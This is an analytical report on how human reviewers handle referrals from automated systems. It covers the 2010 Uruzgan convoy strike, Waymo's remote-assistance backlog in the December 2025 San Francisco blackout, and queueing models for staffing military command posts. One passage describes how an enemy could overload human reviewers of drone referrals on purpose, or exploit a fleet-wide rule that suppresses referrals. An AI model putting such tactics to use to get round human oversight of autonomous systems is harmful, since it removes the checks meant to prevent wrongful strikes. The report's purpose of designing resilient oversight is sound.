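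The helicopter crews had been given an alarming picture from the start. At about 0545 the ground commander had asked Kandahar for an "AirTIC", an informal label for bringing aircraft closer before any fighting starts. The request reached the helicopter base as a "TIC", or troops in contact, meaning soldiers are already exchanging fire. The lead pilot believed that a 12-man team was about to be overrun. The reports of children had also changed as they were passed along, reaching the commander with a qualifier added.

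### Where the convoy was going

The team disagreed even more about where the vehicles were heading. Shortly before 0655, two F-15 fighters flew over, against the ground commander's wishes, and the vehicles turned west. The air controller thought the convoy might be avoiding contact or trying to flank the troops. At 0710 the lead analyst wrote that the vehicles appeared to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be flanking the troops. The drone crew's intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell.

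The pilot never passed on this assessment. He told McHale's team that he had made "the safest calls for our guys on the ground", because wrongly reporting that the convoy was leaving could have exposed them to attack. One investigator, a former brigade commander, understood a conservative call to mean not firing.

Witnesses also disagreed about how soon the vehicles could have reached Khod. They gave their estimates to the investigators afterwards, so the estimates may not match what each person thought that morning.

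| Witness | Estimated time to reach Khod |
|---|---|
| Ground commander | 15 to 20 minutes |
| Fires officer, Kandahar | 35 to 45 minutes |
| Commander of the helicopter team | At least a couple of hours |
| Pilot of the second helicopter | About three hours |

Staff at Kandahar measured the straight-line distance as 12.8 kilometres, or eight miles. The vehicles had rarely exceeded 10 miles an hour, and at that speed the trip would have taken 48 minutes even on a straight road. They had sped up by then, but the tracks wound through mountains, so the commander's estimate was probably too short. His estimate mattered most because the rules allowed him to strike before an attack only if the threat was imminent.

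Seeing the video did not guarantee a better judgement. Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded special operations forces from Bagram, watched the feed and concluded that the convoy was approaching Khod. He admitted to McHale's team that he had not checked a map and had missed the symbol on the video that showed the direction of travel. One investigator put the vehicles about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the gunship first found them and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters fired.

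The ground commander had reasons to fear an attack. His team had been ambushed on an earlier mission, and Afghan soldiers with him said nobody drove there at night with headlights on unless they were coming to fight. Lookouts reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an attack. He also felt the vehicles reacted to every Taliban message, but he could not know where the messages came from. The convoy stopped and started repeatedly, for prayers, punctures and an overheating engine, so some of its movements would have coincided with radio traffic by chance.

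### The command posts at Kandahar and Bagram

The Kandahar command post had the video, the maps, the ground commander's reports and the analysts' chat, so it was in the best position to compare them. A captain with three weeks in the job and little training ran its operations room that night, covering for a major who was away planning another operation. The captain's commander described him as "barely adequate". McHale found that nearly everyone on the night shift was much less experienced than their daytime counterparts, although the director of operations considered 0200 to 0600 the riskiest period.

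The three remaining senior officers were asleep. The director of operations said the situation met the criteria for waking him, but the night captain saw no need to wake anyone. The captain acknowledged the ground commander's reports and occasionally looked at the video and chat. The post's log has no entries for two hours after 0536, when the first message about a child appeared.

A more experienced captain took over at 0735. He needed 15 to 20 minutes to catch up, noticed that the vehicles were moving away from Khod, and fetched Cowan, the lawyer, who arrived shortly after 0800. The contrast with the night captain suggests that experience mattered, but the day captain also arrived after the convoy had turned, when there was more reason to question the threat.

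Petit, the commander at Kandahar, woke only when Benton telephoned from Bagram at 0820. He understood Benton to want a strike. Cowan advised Petit that the grounds were insufficient, because he saw no hostile act or intent on the video and the convoy was moving away. But he later also testified that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout. Another unit offered Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them, and Petit's staff agreed.

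The ground commander did not know about the plan. He had just received intelligence that a northern group was trying to join fighters from the south, and he took the convoy to be that group. He said he told Kandahar between 0820 and 0830 that he was about to clear the helicopters to fire. McHale's team could not verify this because the transcripts it had of the commander's reports ended at 0650. The day captain insisted that his staff would have stopped the attack if they had known.

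The staff in Kandahar also had no quick way to call the commander. The fires officer assumed the team had switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries. To reach the commander, the staff would have had to send a chat message to the drone crew. The crew's pilot would then have radioed the controller, who would have asked the commander to turn on his satellite phone. At 0835, about 15 minutes after Benton's call, the drone crew was already planning what to do once the helicopters opened fire.

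After the first salvo, the helicopter crews saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present, and stopped firing, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The two command posts, one Special Forces and one conventional, then took about 12 hours to report the likely civilian casualties, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

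### What McHale found and recommended

McHale concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that poorly functioning command posts had failed to give the ground commander evidence and analysis to the same effect. The Los Angeles Times reported that the ground commander had ordered the strike based partly on the lead analyst's work, and that McHale was surprised to learn that she was a civilian contractor. The US Air Force (2010) pointed out that the drone had fired no weapons, and it described problems of communication, experience and decision-making among both ground and air units.

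General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. The measures he approved, as listed by U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, focus on training and include harder exercises before deployment, case studies, and standard terminology for stressful operations. A mobile team was to evaluate and train command posts in the field, including in how to identify fighters under the rules of engagement. McChrystal also asked the Air Force for guidance on using remotely piloted aircraft and for a separate investigation of the drone crew. The list includes no minimum level of experience for a night shift and no rule on when to wake a commander, though the most concrete weaknesses McHale found at Kandahar were in these two areas.

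McHale also recommended banning the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility. Gregory shows in Geographical Imaginations that the drone crew spoke of "individuals", "passengers" and "guys" until they thought they saw a rifle, and adopted the term just afterwards. McHale's report counted three positively identified weapons over the whole period, in a country where many civilians own rifles. At 0536, however, the Kandahar log had recorded 43 to 55 people carrying weapons.

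### Would one owner have made a difference?

The ground commander was responsible for the decision to strike, but nobody was responsible for determining who was in the vehicles. The analysts came closest, though they had no contact with the commander and could not hear what the drone crew was telling him. If the lead analyst had been given that responsibility and a direct line to the air controller, her reports of children and her view that the convoy was leaving would have reached the controller without the crew's doubts. She could also have told him that the camera rarely showed the passengers of two of the three vehicles.

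This would have worked only with the right owner. The pilot would have been the natural choice because he had the controls and the radio, but his expectations were already fixed. When no weapons were visible, he said that the men were hiding them under their clothes. When an analyst reported that a child was helping a man load a vehicle, he treated it as a sign of the child's guilt. Making him the owner would have given his interpretation more authority without adding a second opinion.

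The analysts could not have given a correct answer either. Their count at about 0730 included no women and was well short of the more than 30 people in the vehicles. An owner who relied on it might have confidently reported that nearly all the passengers were men of fighting age. "We cannot tell" would have been more accurate, but the ground commander might still not have waited. He had heard about possible children twice before he cleared the strike. His belief in an attack came mainly from the Taliban radio messages, and an owner of the video question could not have explained those away.

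The plan to stop the vehicles would have answered the question without anyone having to interpret the video. An owner might have asked for it much earlier than 0820, perhaps when the analysts first reported a child. The ground commander had requested the helicopters because their crews could identify people better than a jet pilot could, but he had them wait out of earshot so that the convoy would keep coming. A close pass before firing might have revealed the bright clothing that stopped the attack. It would also have alerted any fighters in the convoy, and he already believed that the F-15s had alerted them once.

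## The December 2025 San Francisco blackout: a pool of remote staff overwhelmed

Unlike the AWACS crew and the team that watched the convoy in Uruzgan, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a shared queue of referrals. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic signals. Waymo's cars sent requests for advice faster than its remote staff could answer them, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited.

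### Advice from a general pool

Waymo's remote staff advise the driving software, as Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an operator, whom Waymo calls a remote assistance agent. The agent looks at the scene and sends back information or a suggested path. The software keeps control of the car throughout and may reject the advice. A remote driver, by contrast, steers a vehicle over a video link, so a delay of a fraction of a second can be dangerous.

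In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, writes that each request goes to an available agent certified for that kind of task. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a "general pool" to await a request from another car. The pool is shared, but certification divides it by skill. Only a senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing.

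Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Half were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. None can drive a car in traffic. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but McNamara wrote that nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's operators can take control at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

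McNamara also wrote that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. It sends some requests only as an extra check, when it could confidently proceed without a reply. A slow reply to these usually does no harm, but at dark signals the cars waited for the reply, so delays left them stopped at intersections.

### From the first dark signals to the jams

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post published three days after the blackout began, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent first, under a cautious rule that dated from the company's early deployment. According to the post, a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog, which caused delays that added to the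 congestion.

Waymo (2026) described the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides. The first traffic signals went dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests to remote staff rose far above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

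The city's records cover a longer period. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) report that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. The agency received most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension of new rides. The suspension did not clear the streets, because cars already out still had to finish trips, park or return to a depot.

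An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo. Staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire near Grant Avenue, another Waymo blocked a fire unit. A dispatcher called about it at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, summarised a hearing that a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held on 2 March 2026. The table combines figures from that summary with those from the two filings and the blog post.

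| Measure, 20 December 2025 | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals crossed | More than 7,000 | Company (Waymo) |
| Cars in the affected area, noon to 11 pm | 829 | Company (Waymo) |
| Stops of two minutes or longer in that area | 1,593 | Company (Waymo) |
| Cars that people had to retrieve by hand | At least 63 | City (SFCTA) |
| Reported incidents, 2 pm to midnight | 42, against 6 a week earlier | City (SFMTA) |
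| Dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline | 31, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in all | City (SFMTA) |
| Longest of these calls | 53 minutes, mostly on hold | City (SFMTA) |
| Delay to one city transit vehicle | 41 minutes | City (SFMTA) |

According to SFCTA's summary, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure appears to count stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area and some stopped more than once. The summary's figure for manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's report that the cars drove on by themselves after over 96 percent of the stops.

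The count of 1,593 stops is a poor measure of the harm because it includes waits in ordinary traffic jams, excludes stops shorter than two minutes, and treats a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. Waymo declined at the hearing to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. The city's count of 42 is probably too low, because it covers only reports that named a place, and staff prioritized helping people over recording incidents. Waymo knew of two cases of first responders moving its cars, while the city had documented at least four.

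### One cause behind many requests

The pooling formulas assume that requests arrive independently, but in San Francisco hundreds of cars running the same software met the same unfamiliar condition within a few hours. Probably no part of the city's fleet was quiet enough to free agents for the rest.

The pool extended beyond San Francisco. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in five areas at the time, so about two thirds of them were outside the blackout. But those cars needed agents too, and Waymo sets staffing from forecasts by city, time of day and expected mileage, which leaves only an ordinary margin of spare agents to help San Francisco. A shared pool would also have passed San Francisco's delays on to passengers in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Waymo's filing gives no response times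 for those cities, so it is unknown whether this happened.

Requests for confirmation may not have been enough to overwhelm the pool. If all 7,000 crossings took place between noon and 6 pm, each produced one request, and 70 agents were on duty with no other work, the agents would have kept up unless requests took more than three and a half minutes on average. If half of the crossings had come in the last hour, the limit would have been 72 seconds. Waymo says that an exchange normally takes seconds. The real agents also served other cities, and some may not have been certified for these requests. Still, the estimate suggests that something besides the number of dark signals slowed the replies, such as cases that took far longer than usual or cars that asked repeatedly.

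Before Waymo had explained what happened, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that poor sorting and queueing of requests might be one cause (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). He has seen companies in this industry manage excess requests badly, and argues that this can produce spiralling delays, worse than a shortage of staff would cause by itself. He also suggested two other possibilities: that the cars had lost their wireless connection, or that they had rejected every suggestion the agents made. Waymo's account of a backlog fits his first explanation best.

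Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are stuck in a line, the agent has to free the front one before the others can move, but a queue in order of arrival doesn't account for this. If robotaxi companies' software treats each car as a separate case, as Smith thinks it may, the agent can't see which request would release the others.

Stalled cars may have created more work for remote staff. Unlike a circling drone, a car stopped at an intersection can hold up other cars that then need help themselves. Waymo's filing lists "yielding behind another stationary vehicle" among the reasons for the stops it counted.

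Some of the extra work went to the hotline, because people called Waymo when its cars were in the way. At the hearing, Waymo attributed the slow hotline answers to the surge in requests from its cars. The company hasn't made clear how far the same staff handled both the calls and the cars' requests, though the Event Response Team's duties include dealing with the police. Dispatchers were kept on hold during a day when San Francisco received about 40 percent more emergency calls than average.

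The hotline had trouble before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, during an emergency operation, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo dealt with the problem only after Mayor Daniel Lurie sent a text message. In December Lurie again contacted the company's executives. Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the city's emergency management department, told the hearing that he got through "pretty immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported.

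### Fewer requests, sorted better

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests its cars send. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and Waymo passes this on to the cars there. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In effect, one person makes one decision for the whole region instead of answering hundreds of requests with the same cause. Waymo also added an internal alert for any sudden rise in requests about signals that are not working.

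The drawback is the loss of a human check at each intersection. The value of that check depends on how often agents told cars not to cross, a number that Waymo's public account doesn't include. Agents can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo relied on incorrect information from an agent, which its software is supposed to reject, and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

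The alert and the regional marking are specific to dark signals. After a flood or an earthquake, the cars would send other kinds of request, and someone would have to recognise the common cause. Waymo has a team of incident managers on duty around the clock for such events, with more than 100 specialists on call. It told the hearing that it had also given hotline staff more training and set up a system to prioritise problems.

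Waymo said least about the obvious alternative, adding staff. At the hearing, it declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or to say when it would increase capacity. It had already published both numbers for February, 70 agents and 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. But that average includes parked cars and does not account for certification. Waymo has not published the useful figure, which is the number of agents who could answer a particular kind of request at a particular hour for the cars then on the road.

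Two other companies told Markey how they would respond if their remote staff fell behind. Zoox, which Amazon owns, monitors how busy its staff are and will put fewer robotaxis into service, call in more people or transfer work to another centre. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora designs its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody replies. These are statements of policy, and neither letter mentions a test on the scale of the San Francisco blackout. However, reducing the number of vehicles in service before the queue builds up addresses a problem that adding agents does not solve, since a single event that affects enough vehicles at once can overwhelm any staff a company could afford.

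### The objections of Koopman and Cummings

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the jams an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a fault in the cars' software, Fortune reported. He thought the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

The timetable partly supports him. City dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 pm, nearly three hours before the suspension, and reports peaked after it, which shows how long a fleet takes to clear. Waymo's managers answered that they wanted riders to reach their destinations safely, and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic. By Waymo's account, the flood of requests started only at 5 pm. To suspend service earlier, the company would have had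 to act on complaints from city dispatchers, who were waiting on hold, while its own figures still looked normal.

Missy Cummings, a co-author of the MIT studies of operator pairs and now at George Mason University, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman wanted companies to prove they could cope with an earthquake. Both argued that robotaxi companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

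Backup staff would help with a spike in requests as long as the cars could still reach them. An earthquake might also bring down the wireless network, so the cars would need a safe way to clear the road without remote advice. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. It also reports 90 percent fewer collisions with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles, but this company figure does not measure how often its cars hold up ambulances.

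### Disclosure, regulation and new incidents

Waymo first refused to give the state regulator its number of stops, claiming confidentiality on 9 January 2026. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the city was still collecting evidence on how the stalled cars had affected first responders. Three weeks after its refusal, Waymo voluntarily released the figure but reserved the right to withhold such data in future.

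Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Markey (2026) then urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced a bill that would set standards for operators' location and qualifications, signal delay and reporting. Signal delay contributed little to the waits during the blackout, because the median one-way delay to the Philippines is a quarter of a second and the cars waited for minutes.

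San Francisco asked the state for emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet and that companies rehearse with local agencies. In May, staff at the Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during disruptions. On 14 August they approved its expansion into more of California (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout and the risk of blocked trolley tracks. The staff set the protest aside because they were reviewing only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing rules, and the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for road safety.

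Waymo's cars have since blocked streets in San Francisco for other reasons. In holiday gridlock around 4 July 2026, idling Waymos ran out of charge and obstructed traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). On 18 November, a storm flooded streets across the Bay Area. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused jams because they could not get through the water.

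Waymo said it had tracked the November storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). That looks like the earlier action Koopman wanted, although a forecast storm gives more warning than a substation fire. In both incidents a single cause affected many cars, but there is no sign that a shortage of remote staff led to the November pause.

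The possible scale of such an event is still growing. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation, puts the fleet at more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities. It also cites Cummings's estimate that each delay of this kind takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve.

### What a military fleet would share with the robotaxis

No military fleet was involved in the blackout, so the comparison is an inference. The feature most likely to carry over is identical software. If fifty drones use the same image classifier and an enemy starts to use a new kind of decoy, all fifty may refer it to their operators on the same morning. Smoke, jammed navigation signals or a faulty software update could also cause a surge of referrals. A fleet with a mix of sensors and software would be less likely to send all its referrals at once.

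A drone waiting for review can circle or fly home without blocking a road, but the delay results in lost surveillance or a stopped convoy. Ground robots on a narrow route are more like the robotaxis, because one that halts can trap those behind it. Military referrals may also take longer to answer than Waymo's, since a Waymo agent often only confirmed what the car was about to do.

The largest difference from the blackout is that an enemy can overload the reviewers on purpose. An enemy who learns which inputs make the platforms refer cases to reviewers can produce those inputs, and can time them for an attack elsewhere. This makes Waymo's most promising remedy risky to copy. Telling a whole fleet to stop requesting help with dark signals is fairly safe when a power company has confirmed the outage. But if a command post told its drones to stop referring a certain shape because the first forty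 had been decoys, the enemy could then put a real weapon under that shape.

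## Staffing a command post for a surge of referrals

The San Francisco blackout overwhelmed remote staff who covered Waymo's whole fleet from several sites. A military command post, which may have half a dozen operators in a tent, can keep more people on duty than it normally needs, or get help from another post or the next shift. How useful that help is depends on the size of the surge and, above all, on whether neighbouring posts are overloaded at the same time.

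### Command posts in the US Army

A command post is the headquarters from which a commander and staff control an operation. Referrals from drones would most naturally go to its current operations cell, which tracks what is happening and passes on requests. The Army's techniques manual for command posts, ATP 6-0.5, calls this cell "the focal point for controlling the execution of operations" (quoted on the Army officers' advice website The Company Leader, 2020).

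Command posts work around the clock in shifts, and on each shift a battle captain runs the operations floor. In a battalion, the battle captain may be a lieutenant, who manages all the information entering and leaving the main command post and has to perform like a captain with several more years of schooling, according to The Company Leader's *The Battalion Battle Captain* (2023). The Company Leader's *The Brigade Battle Captain* (2021) states that the battle captain at brigade level is not a decision-maker. When a unit asks for artillery or another asset, the battle captain finds the person who can approve the request and connects the two. These are officers' accounts of their own jobs, not doctrine, but they describe a full-time job even before any referrals arrive.

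The number of people on a shift depends mainly on what the unit has. *News from the Front*, an Army lessons-learned publication, advises sergeants to build the post's roster from the document that lists the unit's authorised personnel and equipment. This method shows who is available, but not how many referrals they could answer in an hour. A post that needs more people has to ask for staff on loan from elsewhere (augmentation).

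The Army has begun to question the fixed daily schedule of meetings that its staffs follow. Harrell, Villanueva and colleagues imagine a division that loses half its bridging equipment in the middle of a river crossing. The commander needs a plan at once, but the next meeting for working out options is three hours away. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in Large-scale Combat Operations Part 1* (2024) recommends a less structured rhythm for large-scale combat. A command post handling a surge of referrals needs the same flexibility, but on a scale of minutes.

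Command posts are also getting smaller. Army Doctrine Note 1-26 describes how to replace a single static headquarters with a network of small nodes that are harder to find and destroy, according to a video from DVIDS, the US military's media service. An Army doctrine note quoted in DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum* (2026) says that using the large posts of the Iraq and Afghanistan years against a modern adversary would be "suicidal".

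Dispersing a command post's operators makes referrals wait longer. If six operators receive two referrals a minute and each referral takes one operator two minutes, the average wait is 17 seconds by the Erlang C formula. If the six split into two nodes of three, each with half the referrals and its own queue, the average wait rises to 53 seconds. A network link could let the nodes share one queue, but every transmission helps an enemy locate them, and the post needs a plan for working as two separate queues when the link fails.

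Public accounts of AI-assisted targeting cells and remote drone centres rarely give the arrival rates and handling times needed to work out their staffing. U.S. Army doctrine on drones is also unsettled. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine office, says in the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* that most of the past year's effort went into fielding the systems and learning to use them. The numbers in the rest of this section are therefore hypothetical unless a source is named.

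### The square-root rule

Call centres have a standard rule for the number of people on duty. The load is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean handling time, so 2 referrals a minute at two minutes each make a load of 4 operators. With exactly four operators the queue would grow without limit, so the rule adds a margin:

operators = load + β × √load

The planner chooses β, and a larger β means shorter waits. The rule uses a square root because arrivals are random. With unlimited staff, the number of busy operators would vary around the load with a standard deviation of √load, so β is the number of standard deviations the margin covers. With a load of 4 and β = 1, the rule gives 4 + 2 = 6 operators, as in the post described above.

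The margin grows more slowly than the load. At the same β, a load of 100 needs only ten extra operators, and merging two posts with a combined load of 8 cuts the total needed from twelve operators to eleven. The pooling gain here is fewer staff instead of shorter waits.

Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010), in *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, trace the square-root staffing rule to Erlang and point out its weakness, that the planner has to know the average arrival rate. They tested this on a European bank's call centre, which received an average of 943 calls between 8 and 10 on Monday mornings. If calls arrived randomly at a known rate, that number would vary by about 3 percent from week to week, but it varied by 26.5 percent. On Sundays, when the average was 139 calls, it varied by 148 percent instead of the expected 8.5.

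A surge is an extreme case of the same problem. Suppose referrals to the hypothetical post rise from 2 to 6 a minute, which raises the load from 4 operators' worth of work to 12. The post's margin of two operators covers one standard deviation of ordinary variation, but the surge adds work for eight. To maintain the same quality of service, the post would need 12 operators plus a margin of 3.5 (one standard deviation at the higher load), or about 16, most of whom would have little to do for the rest of the day.

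When uncertainty about the referral rate outweighs the random clumping of referrals, Bassamboo and colleagues recommend ignoring the clumping and choosing staff numbers the way a newspaper seller chooses how many copies to buy before knowing the day's demand. The planner adds staff until the chance that demand exceeds capacity falls to the cost of the capacity to answer one more referral, divided by the cost of leaving one unanswered. If the post spends a tenth of its time at 6 referrals a minute and the rest at 2, the rule gives either four operators or twelve. Twelve is right if leaving a referral unanswered costs more than ten times as much as the staff time to answer it.

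Nobody can put an exact value on catching a roadside bomb, but a commander can probably say whether missing one is more than ten times as bad as using two minutes of an analyst's time. Often it will be, and the main constraint is that the twelve people aren't available. The method also suits large operations better than small ones. At a load of 4, random clumping alone shifts the load by about half, so a post this size needs both kinds of margin.

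### A notional surge in one post and in two

Suppose the surge lasts ten minutes. The six operators can answer 3 referrals a minute and receive 6, so 30 are waiting at the end, and the last one to arrive waits ten minutes. Referrals then fall back to 2 a minute, so the queue shrinks by only one a minute and takes another half hour to clear. Three quarters of the total waiting happens after the surge ends.

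Now suppose that two such posts share one queue. The last referral's wait is

wait = T × (L / s − 1)

where T is the length of the surge, L the load during it and s the number of operators. This treats arrivals and answers as steady flows, so real queues would scatter around the results.

| Arrangement | Load during the surge | Waiting at the end | Last referral waits | Time to clear the queue afterwards |
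|---|---|---|---|---|
| One post alone, 6 operators | 12 | 30 | 10 min | 30 min |
| Two posts pooled, one surges | 16 | 20 | 3.3 min | 10 min |
| Two posts pooled, both surge | 24 | 60 | 10 min | 30 min |
| Pooled, one surges, handling 10% longer | 17.6 | 25 | 4.7 min | 17.5 min |
| Pooled, both surge, handling 10% longer | 26.4 | 65 | 12 min | 45 min |

If only one post surges, pooling cuts the longest wait by two thirds because the other post has spare capacity. If both surge, neither has spare capacity, so the pool does exactly as well as two separate posts, and any coordination cost makes it worse. In that case, a ten percent increase in handling time lengthens the wait by two minutes and the recovery by a quarter of an hour. The 12.8-second marking delay in the 24-robot study would add close to ten percent to a two-minute case.

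The same ten percent increase in handling time also matters in quiet hours. Without it, pooling would cut the average wait at the ordinary rate from 17 seconds to 4. With it, each referral takes 12 seconds longer to handle, and the total time from arrival to answer is about 2 minutes 22 seconds in the pool, compared with 2 minutes 17 seconds in separate posts. A permanent merger would therefore help these two posts a lot when one of them is overloaded, but it would leave them slightly worse off on an ordinary day and worse off when both are overloaded.

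### Referrals that arrive in one burst

Staff have a little time to react to a ten-minute surge, but a smoke plume or a faulty software update may trigger dozens of referrals within seconds. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025) prove in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* that the extra staff needed for such bursts must grow in direct proportion to the size of the burst, not to its square root. They also show that waits can be long even when utilisation is low.

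In a second notional case, 24 drones refer the same event at the same moment once an hour, and nothing else arrives. Each referral takes a fixed two minutes to review, so the hourly work is 48 minutes, a load of 0.8, for which the square-root rule gives two operators. With two operators, the last pair of referrals waits 22 minutes. With six operators, each busy 13 percent of the time, three quarters of the referrals still wait, and the average wait across all 24 is three minutes. Starting on every referral at once would require 24 operators.

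As before, pooling helps only when the surge doesn't hit both posts at once. If only one post's drones saw the event, pooling twelve operators from two posts would cut the average wait from three minutes to one. If each post received 24 referrals, the average wait would still be three minutes.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), an earlier version of the work, was about remote support for driverless cars, where the batches are deliberate. When a car meets something it cannot handle, a simulator generates many possible next moments and sends them to many remote drivers at once, so that the car has an answer ready whichever one happens. Larger batches make the car safer but are harder to staff. Commanders who want three analysts to judge every doubtful image would face the same trade-off, because each referral would become a batch of three.

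The published paper applies the theory to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City. Daw and colleagues find that the city gained significantly from hiring more tracers than national guidance recommended, and that it might have gained more by changing the pattern in which cases reached them. Software at a command post could similarly group 24 referrals of one plume into a single case for one operator. This would remove the burst, but a wrong answer would then apply to all 24 referrals.

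### Four ways to divide twelve operators

The two notional posts have twelve operators between them. They could share them in at least four ways.

Full pooling merges the two posts' queues into one.

With overflow, each post keeps its own queue. An operator with no local work takes a referral from the other post only when more than a set number, here five, are waiting there.

With a floating reserve, five operators stay in each post, and the remaining two, trained to work in either, go wherever the queue is longer.

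In the fourth arrangement, one operator stops answering referrals and becomes a dispatcher, assigning each referral on arrival to a named owner in either post.

The table assumes that a referral takes ten percent longer when its operator comes from outside the post or works across both.

| Design | One post surges: last referral there waits | Other post's referrals | Both surge |
|---|---|---|---|
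| Separate posts | 10 min | Hardly affected | 10 min |
| Full pooling | 4.7 min | Wait up to 4.7 min | 12 min |
| Overflow above five waiting | 5.7 min | Hardly affected | 10 min |
| Floating reserve of two | 7.6 min | Hardly affected | 10.3 min |
| Human dispatcher, eleven operators | 6.0 min | Wait up to 6 min | 14 min |

Overflow keeps waits at the overloaded post within a minute of those under full pooling and protects the other post. It does no harm when both are overloaded, because nobody has time to help. It resembles the rule that worked for the Dutch motoring club. Its weakness is the threshold, which makes operators switch between unfamiliar sectors on ordinary days if it is too low and delays help if it is too high.

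The reserve does less because two people can handle only so many referrals, and because the other post's spare capacity isn't shared. It also weakens both posts in quiet hours, when referrals would wait an average of 66 seconds with five operators instead of 17 with six, unless the floaters helped out then too. In return, only two people have to know both posts' platforms and procedures, and a unit can train for that. The ten percent overhead would probably shrink for people who worked in both places every week.

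The dispatcher does worse than full pooling in every column of the table because one of the twelve no longer answers referrals. But the main reason to have a dispatcher, which the table leaves out, is that each referral has an owner from its first minute. That owner can request older footage while finishing something else, much as the Sacramento physicians chased test results. The dispatcher can also send a drone's second referral to whoever answered its first. If these effects made handling time five percent shorter than in separate posts, instead of ten percent longer, the last referral would wait 3.8 minutes when one post surged and 10.7 minutes when both did.

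A human dispatcher can become a bottleneck, however. If each assignment takes 15 seconds, the normal 4 referrals a minute from the two posts already take up all of the dispatcher's time. Software that assigns cases by a fixed rule would avoid this and free the twelfth operator. The battle captain's work already includes matching requests with the right people, but that officer could not both dispatch referrals and track the battle in a surge. The battle captain would be better used to handle exceptions, such as a case whose owner has been silent for too long.

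Another drawback of assigning cases on arrival is that a referral can get stuck behind a long one while another operator is idle. The dispatcher has to be able to move the waiting referral, but the move should take effect only when the new owner accepts it, so that the software doesn't reproduce the missing handoff of 1994.

### Why a little sharing goes a long way

This question arose in manufacturing before it arose in call centres. In *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, Jordan and Graves (1995) asked how many products each of a car maker's plants should be able to build when demand for each product is uncertain. They concluded that if each plant can build just a few products, the company gets most of the benefit of plants that can build everything, as long as the overlaps link the plants and products into chains.

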